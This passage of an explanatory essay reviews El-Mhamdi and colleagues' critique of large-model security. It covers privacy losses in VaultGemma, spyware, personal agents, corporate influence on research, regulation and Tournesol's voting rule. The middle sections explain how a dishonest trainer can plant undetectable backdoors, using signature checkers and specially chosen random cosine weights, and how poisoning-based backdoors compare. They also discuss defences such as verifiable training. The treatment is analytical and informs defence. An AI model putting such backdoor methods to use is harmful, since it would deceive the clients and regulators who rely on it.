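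The loss of accuracy was large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, it scored 39 percent, while a 2019 version of GPT-2 scored 48 percent. Google judged it comparable overall to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training methods may account for some of its lead over VaultGemma.

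In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, a model twice its size trained on the same data mixture. They had both models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3 percent of Gemma 2's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was trained before those Wikipedia articles existed.

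A smaller experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests why. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it failed to learn them even then. The training set was tiny, which makes differential privacy hurt performance more than usual, but the mechanism is general. The noise hides anything rare, whether a patient's diagnosis or an obscure fact about malaria. El-Mhamdi and colleagues predicted this trade-off, although VaultGemma shows that a model can still be usable despite it.

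### Secrets in other people's data

Even perfect protection of each user's own data could leave their secrets exposed, because much of what is private about a person is in data that others produce. Parents discuss a child's illness by email, and a careless employee can reveal a company's secrets. Differential privacy compares training with and without *one* user's data, so it guarantees little about a secret that appears in many users' data. If fifteen relatives and friends write about the same illness, a strict budget of ε = 1 per person adds up to ε = 15 for the group, which allows the probability of a given training outcome to change by a factor of up to e^15.

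Genetics provides the clearest case. In 2018, investigators identified the "Golden State Killer", a murderer who had escaped the Californian police for decades, by tracing his relatives through a genealogy database that did not contain his own DNA profile. Refusing to take a DNA test would not have protected him. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that privacy is a collective problem and call for "correlated" differential privacy, which would account for such links between people. It is unclear how far this could go, because medicine needs to know which diseases run in families, and a model that learns this also learns something about every patient's relatives.

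Their other example is Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone and read what is on it. Attackers have used it on the phones of targets and of people close to them. Once it is on a journalist's phone, it exposes the journalist's sources, even if those sources are careful with their own phones.

El Mhamdi and colleagues name Morocco and the United Arab Emirates among the governments for which Pegasus was used, citing reports by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. El Mhamdi had a personal connection to the subject, since spyware had also been used against Mamfakinch. In June 2020, Amnesty International reported finding traces of Pegasus attacks on the phone of Omar Radi, one of the journalists whom fake Facebook accounts later attacked. The Moroccan government rejected the finding and demanded proof. In 2021, after an international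 group of news organisations named Morocco as a suspected client of NSO, the government denied ever acquiring such software.

Pegasus attacks differ from commercial data collection in method and purpose. An intelligence service breaks into the phones of chosen people to learn their secrets, while a keyboard company gathers typing from millions of people to improve a product. Differential privacy offers no defence against spyware, which copies messages directly from the phone. The authors connect spyware to commercial data collection by arguing that keyboard software that records typing for a company's benefit creates a record spyware can steal. They do not describe a case in which Pegasus obtained messages from a keyboard's stored data, and spyware that controls a phone can read messages without that data.

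### Personal agents

Since El-Mhamdi and colleagues wrote their paper, companies have begun offering software with wider access than a keyboard has. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

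An agent that manages someone's email has to read it unencrypted, including messages from people who never agreed to share them with the agent's maker. If the company also trains a model on those messages, differential privacy can limit what the model later reveals. It cannot stop an agent from passing on a message it is reading, because the guarantee covers training and not what the agent does with the inbox afterwards.

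## Control by a few companies, and the proposed remedies

The companies that make keyboards, agents and recommenders can also tamper with them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a company could plant a backdoor in the filter that removes banned posts. An ally who knew how to trigger it could then alter a banned post imperceptibly so that the filter let it through or a recommender spread it widely. Because this threat comes from whoever trains the model, rather than from users as poisoning does, it is a more direct argument against leaving training to a few companies.

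### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The warning rests on a result by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it set aside and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, and it sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier always approves their loans.

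The firm can do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. It adds a signature checker to the classifier that tests whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier handles them normally. When one does, the checker overrides the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can alter any classifier in this way, and that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. Both the proof and digital signatures depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

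Nobody can detect this backdoor by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. An examiner who can read the model's weights may still notice the signature checker, which the construction does not try to hide. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability against such an examiner only for two types of small network with a single hidden layer. One type approves an application *x* when the sum of the terms *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)) is positive. An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the numbers *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the *g*ᵢ so that adding a secret vector to any application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each term then changes sign, which reverses the decision.

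Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A client who checked the training data and the program would find nothing wrong, because the firm has tampered only with the random numbers. But the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the secret vector.

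El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that the 2022 result covers any machine-learning framework with a central server. That claim is too broad when outsiders can read the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended undetectability to deep networks, but only to those with a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers respond to changes. They also report that in the 2022 cosine network an outsider can find misleading inputs at least as effective as the key holder's, so holding the key gives no advantage. Neither paper's proof for visible weights covers the language models and recommenders that companies normally deploy.

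A trainer nevertheless has an advantage over an outsider who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, attacker and defender succeeded together, and when it was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which the weights do not supply. The result does not apply to a trainer who edits the weights or chooses the random numbers.

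A platform that runs its own recommender has little need for a backdoor, because it can change the rankings directly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the secrecy of these systems is worrying enough even without backdoors. Backdoors matter more when someone else relies on the model, such as a customer, or a regulator that has approved it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want training to be fully decentralised and verifiable. Of the two, verification offers more protection against backdoors, because a decentralised project could still hide one if its training were not checked. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The trainer would then have to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. A single company could train a model under these checks. Producing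 the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the method does not help a client who hired the trainer for its expertise and does not know which program to ask for.

### Companies and the research on their products

A proof can show that a company could tamper with a model, but finding out whether any company has done so takes independent research. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the companies influence this research too. They cite a 2020 Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, and compare the practice to campaigns by the tobacco, sugar and oil industries.

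Their own paper came out in 2022 as *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models*. That version contains the footnote about Google's approval system and lists El Mhamdi under École Polytechnique alone. The May 2023 revision changed the title but kept the footnote. In April 2023, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that Google's reviewers had asked El Mhamdi for substantial changes. He refused, released the paper through École Polytechnique and resigned from Google in 2023, partly over what he called research censorship.

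The footnote does not list the changes the reviewers wanted. Google did explain its objection in a better-known case. Timnit Gebru left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), one argument in the draft was that such models tend to benefit wealthy organisations because of the resources they require. VentureBeat reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including recent work on reducing bias. Nearly 800 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

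An objection like Dean's can be fair. For example, a reviewer could reasonably have questioned the rule in El Mhamdi's paper that users must far outnumber parameters, because the paper's privacy theorem does not support it. But a company that sells large models has a financial interest in how a paper describes their dangers, which a journal's referees usually do not have. Without the reviewers' comments, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers objected to errors or to the conclusion.

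Companies do publish unwelcome results. Google reported how much accuracy VaultGemma lost because of its privacy protections, and Anthropic's researchers helped to show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. Such papers show that company review does not block all criticism, but readers cannot tell from them how much it blocks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask scientists to examine optimistic claims about safety and privacy more strictly, and to favour security research when they hire, promote and award grants.

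The 2025 position paper *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen others including El Mhamdi, returns to the question of who directs research. It argues that people who appear to agree on pursuing artificial general intelligence often mean different things by it. It also argues that talk of AGI makes a choice about values look like a technical matter, and that a goal can prevail because money and circumstances favour it. The paper recommends that researchers name specific goals, pursue several at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. The rapid progress of general-purpose models since then is evidence that a vague goal can still produce results, though it doesn't settle who should choose the goal.

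### Whether smaller developers would be safer

The theorems on privacy and poisoning give no reason to prefer small developers, because they apply no matter who does the averaging. Under the privacy theorem, the minimum squared error is a hundred times as large for a developer with a tenth of the users. Decentralised training without a trusted server also brings back the Byzantine generals problem.

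A stronger argument for having many developers is that it limits the damage from a single failure. An attacker who manipulates one dominant recommender reaches its whole audience, but would have to repeat the attack to reach the same people through ten independent ones. This protection disappears if all ten build on the same base model or copy the same poisoned web pages.

Large companies also have more resources to fight fake accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that Facebook removed six billion in 2019 alone, which no small social network could match. They take the figure as a sign of how large the attack is. The figure does not show how many fake accounts remained, and the network that Sabir traced in Morocco stayed on Facebook for more than three years.

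Dominance also does not explain rushed releases well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a race among companies, universities and military agencies, and a company with no rivals would have less reason to hurry. Fortune (2023) quoted a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, who wrote that the company had "no secret sauce" and worried that customers would not pay when others offered models of similar quality for free. Breaking up the largest companies could intensify this pressure. If securing a model makes it less accurate, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, rules that bind every competitor would address the problem more directly than breakups would.

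Sernau worried about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Few companies can therefore keep the ability to *use* a strong model to themselves for long.

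Training one is harder, and Amazon is not a small developer. Published weights let outsiders run and examine a model, but they do not reveal what data it learned from or, in the special networks described above, expose a backdoor. They do even less to reduce companies' control of recommenders, because a rival with a perfect copy of YouTube's program would still lack YouTube's viewers and the record of what they watch.

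### Certification and a moratorium

The 2022 version of the paper recommends that regulators require testing and auditing before large-scale deployment, as they do for drugs and vaccines. The 2023 revision calls for a presumption of non-compliance, under which a model would count as breaking the rules until its developer showed otherwise.

A developer would find it hard to show that a model is secure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. They cite TikTok, which removed content under #StoptheSteal but missed #StoptheStealing. By their own reasoning, no developer could prove that a highly accurate model trained on user data is secure, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban on these models. Unlike a drug, a recommender also keeps changing after approval, because it keeps learning. Regulators could more realistically certify how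 a company trains its model, for instance by checking where the data came from and who chose the random numbers.

European Union law places part of this burden on companies. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, must show that their systems comply with the law before putting them on the market, although many may do the assessment themselves. The European Parliament had proposed classifying the recommenders of the largest social networks as high-risk, but the final law left them out. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but does not need a licence to release it.

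The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers recommenders. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year and pay for independent audits. They can keep operating meanwhile, and the European Commission has to prove any breach. Since October 2025, researchers who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding have also been able to request internal data from these platforms through national regulators. This partly answers El Mhamdi's complaint in 2019 that academics cannot see how a platform weighs users' behaviour. Platforms can ask regulators to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

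The paper also calls for a moratorium on developing, deploying and selling large models in both the public and private sectors. The moratorium would extend to any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied user data, which includes most large recommenders. The 2022 text does not specify how long it should last, who would enforce it or what would end it. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and a moratorium in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

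Pausing only recommenders would be easier, because a platform can show posts in chronological order instead. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option not based on profiling the user. It is less certain whether a pause would help, since changing the ranking during the 2020 American election had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

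### Proof that an account belongs to a person

To limit fake accounts, the 2023 revision recommends proof of personhood, a credential that ties each account to one real person. Cryptographic methods can in principle let users prove they hold such a credential without revealing which one.

How much proof of personhood helps depends on the kind of attack. If a dozen people run twenty accounts, as in El Mhamdi's 2019 example, it reduces the accounts to twelve. It would do far more against one person running a million accounts. It cannot stop paid supporters who post under their own credentials or sincere users who repeat falsehoods, and people may sell or lend their credentials.

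The credentials could also endanger the dissidents whom El Mhamdi wants to protect. A government that issues them and can link them to accounts can identify an anonymous critic without spyware. People without official documents could be excluded altogether. A commercial badge avoids some of these problems but may prove very little about who holds it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data, which was another reason for the fine.

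### Tournesol

El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the main thing AI developers lack may be a large and secure database of reliable human judgments. They point to Tournesol, a project in which volunteers compare videos and say which should be recommended more widely. Hoang, one of the co-authors, has a stake in the project. He is its co-founder and president, according to his Polytechnique Insights profile, and the paper lists it as his affiliation.

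Hoang and others describe the method in *Solidago*, a paper on the project's scoring system. The system first estimates how far it can trust each account, using evidence such as the account's email address and other users' willingness to vouch for it. It turns each volunteer's comparisons into scores, puts different people's scores on a common scale and combines them with a rule related to the median. In its simplest form, the rule chooses the score *z* that minimises

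*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ *w*ₙ|*z* − *x*ₙ|,

where *x*ₙ is volunteer *n*'s score for a video and *w*ₙ is that volunteer's voting weight. The first term pulls the result towards zero when few people have voted. A smaller *L* strengthens that pull, and no volunteer can move the result by more than *L* × *w*ₙ.

Suppose that *L* = 0.1 and three volunteers of weight 1 each give a video a score of 1. The combined score is 0.3, which is low because there are only three votes. If a hostile fourth volunteer of the same weight gives the video −10, the combined score falls to 0.2, and a score of −1,000 would have the same effect. With the −10 vote, an ordinary average would fall from 1 to −1.75.

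Each judgment is a single number, so attackers cannot hide many small deviations in it as they can in a large model's gradients. But the rule provides no way to tell which volunteers are right, so if most of them dislike accurate videos about vaccines, those videos will get low scores. People who volunteer to compare videos are also unlikely to resemble YouTube's viewers.

Tournesol is also limited by the labour of its volunteers, who should have watched the videos they compare. Comparing a million videos ten times each takes five million judgments, since each judgment covers two videos. Tournesol can therefore recommend a selection of good videos more easily than it can replace a system that ranks almost everything on YouTube.

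Even a good public recommender needs an audience, and the platforms control where people see recommendations. In *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a note for France's national digital council, Anne Alombert argues that the state should limit the power of platforms before it tries to control what citizens do on them. Alombert supports both citizen-run recommendation algorithms and the "unbundling" of social networks, which would let another organisation provide one part of a network's service, such as its recommendations. Users could then choose Tournesol's ranking without leaving the site where their friends and favourite channels are. The network would still hold the record of their behaviour unless the law separated that as well.
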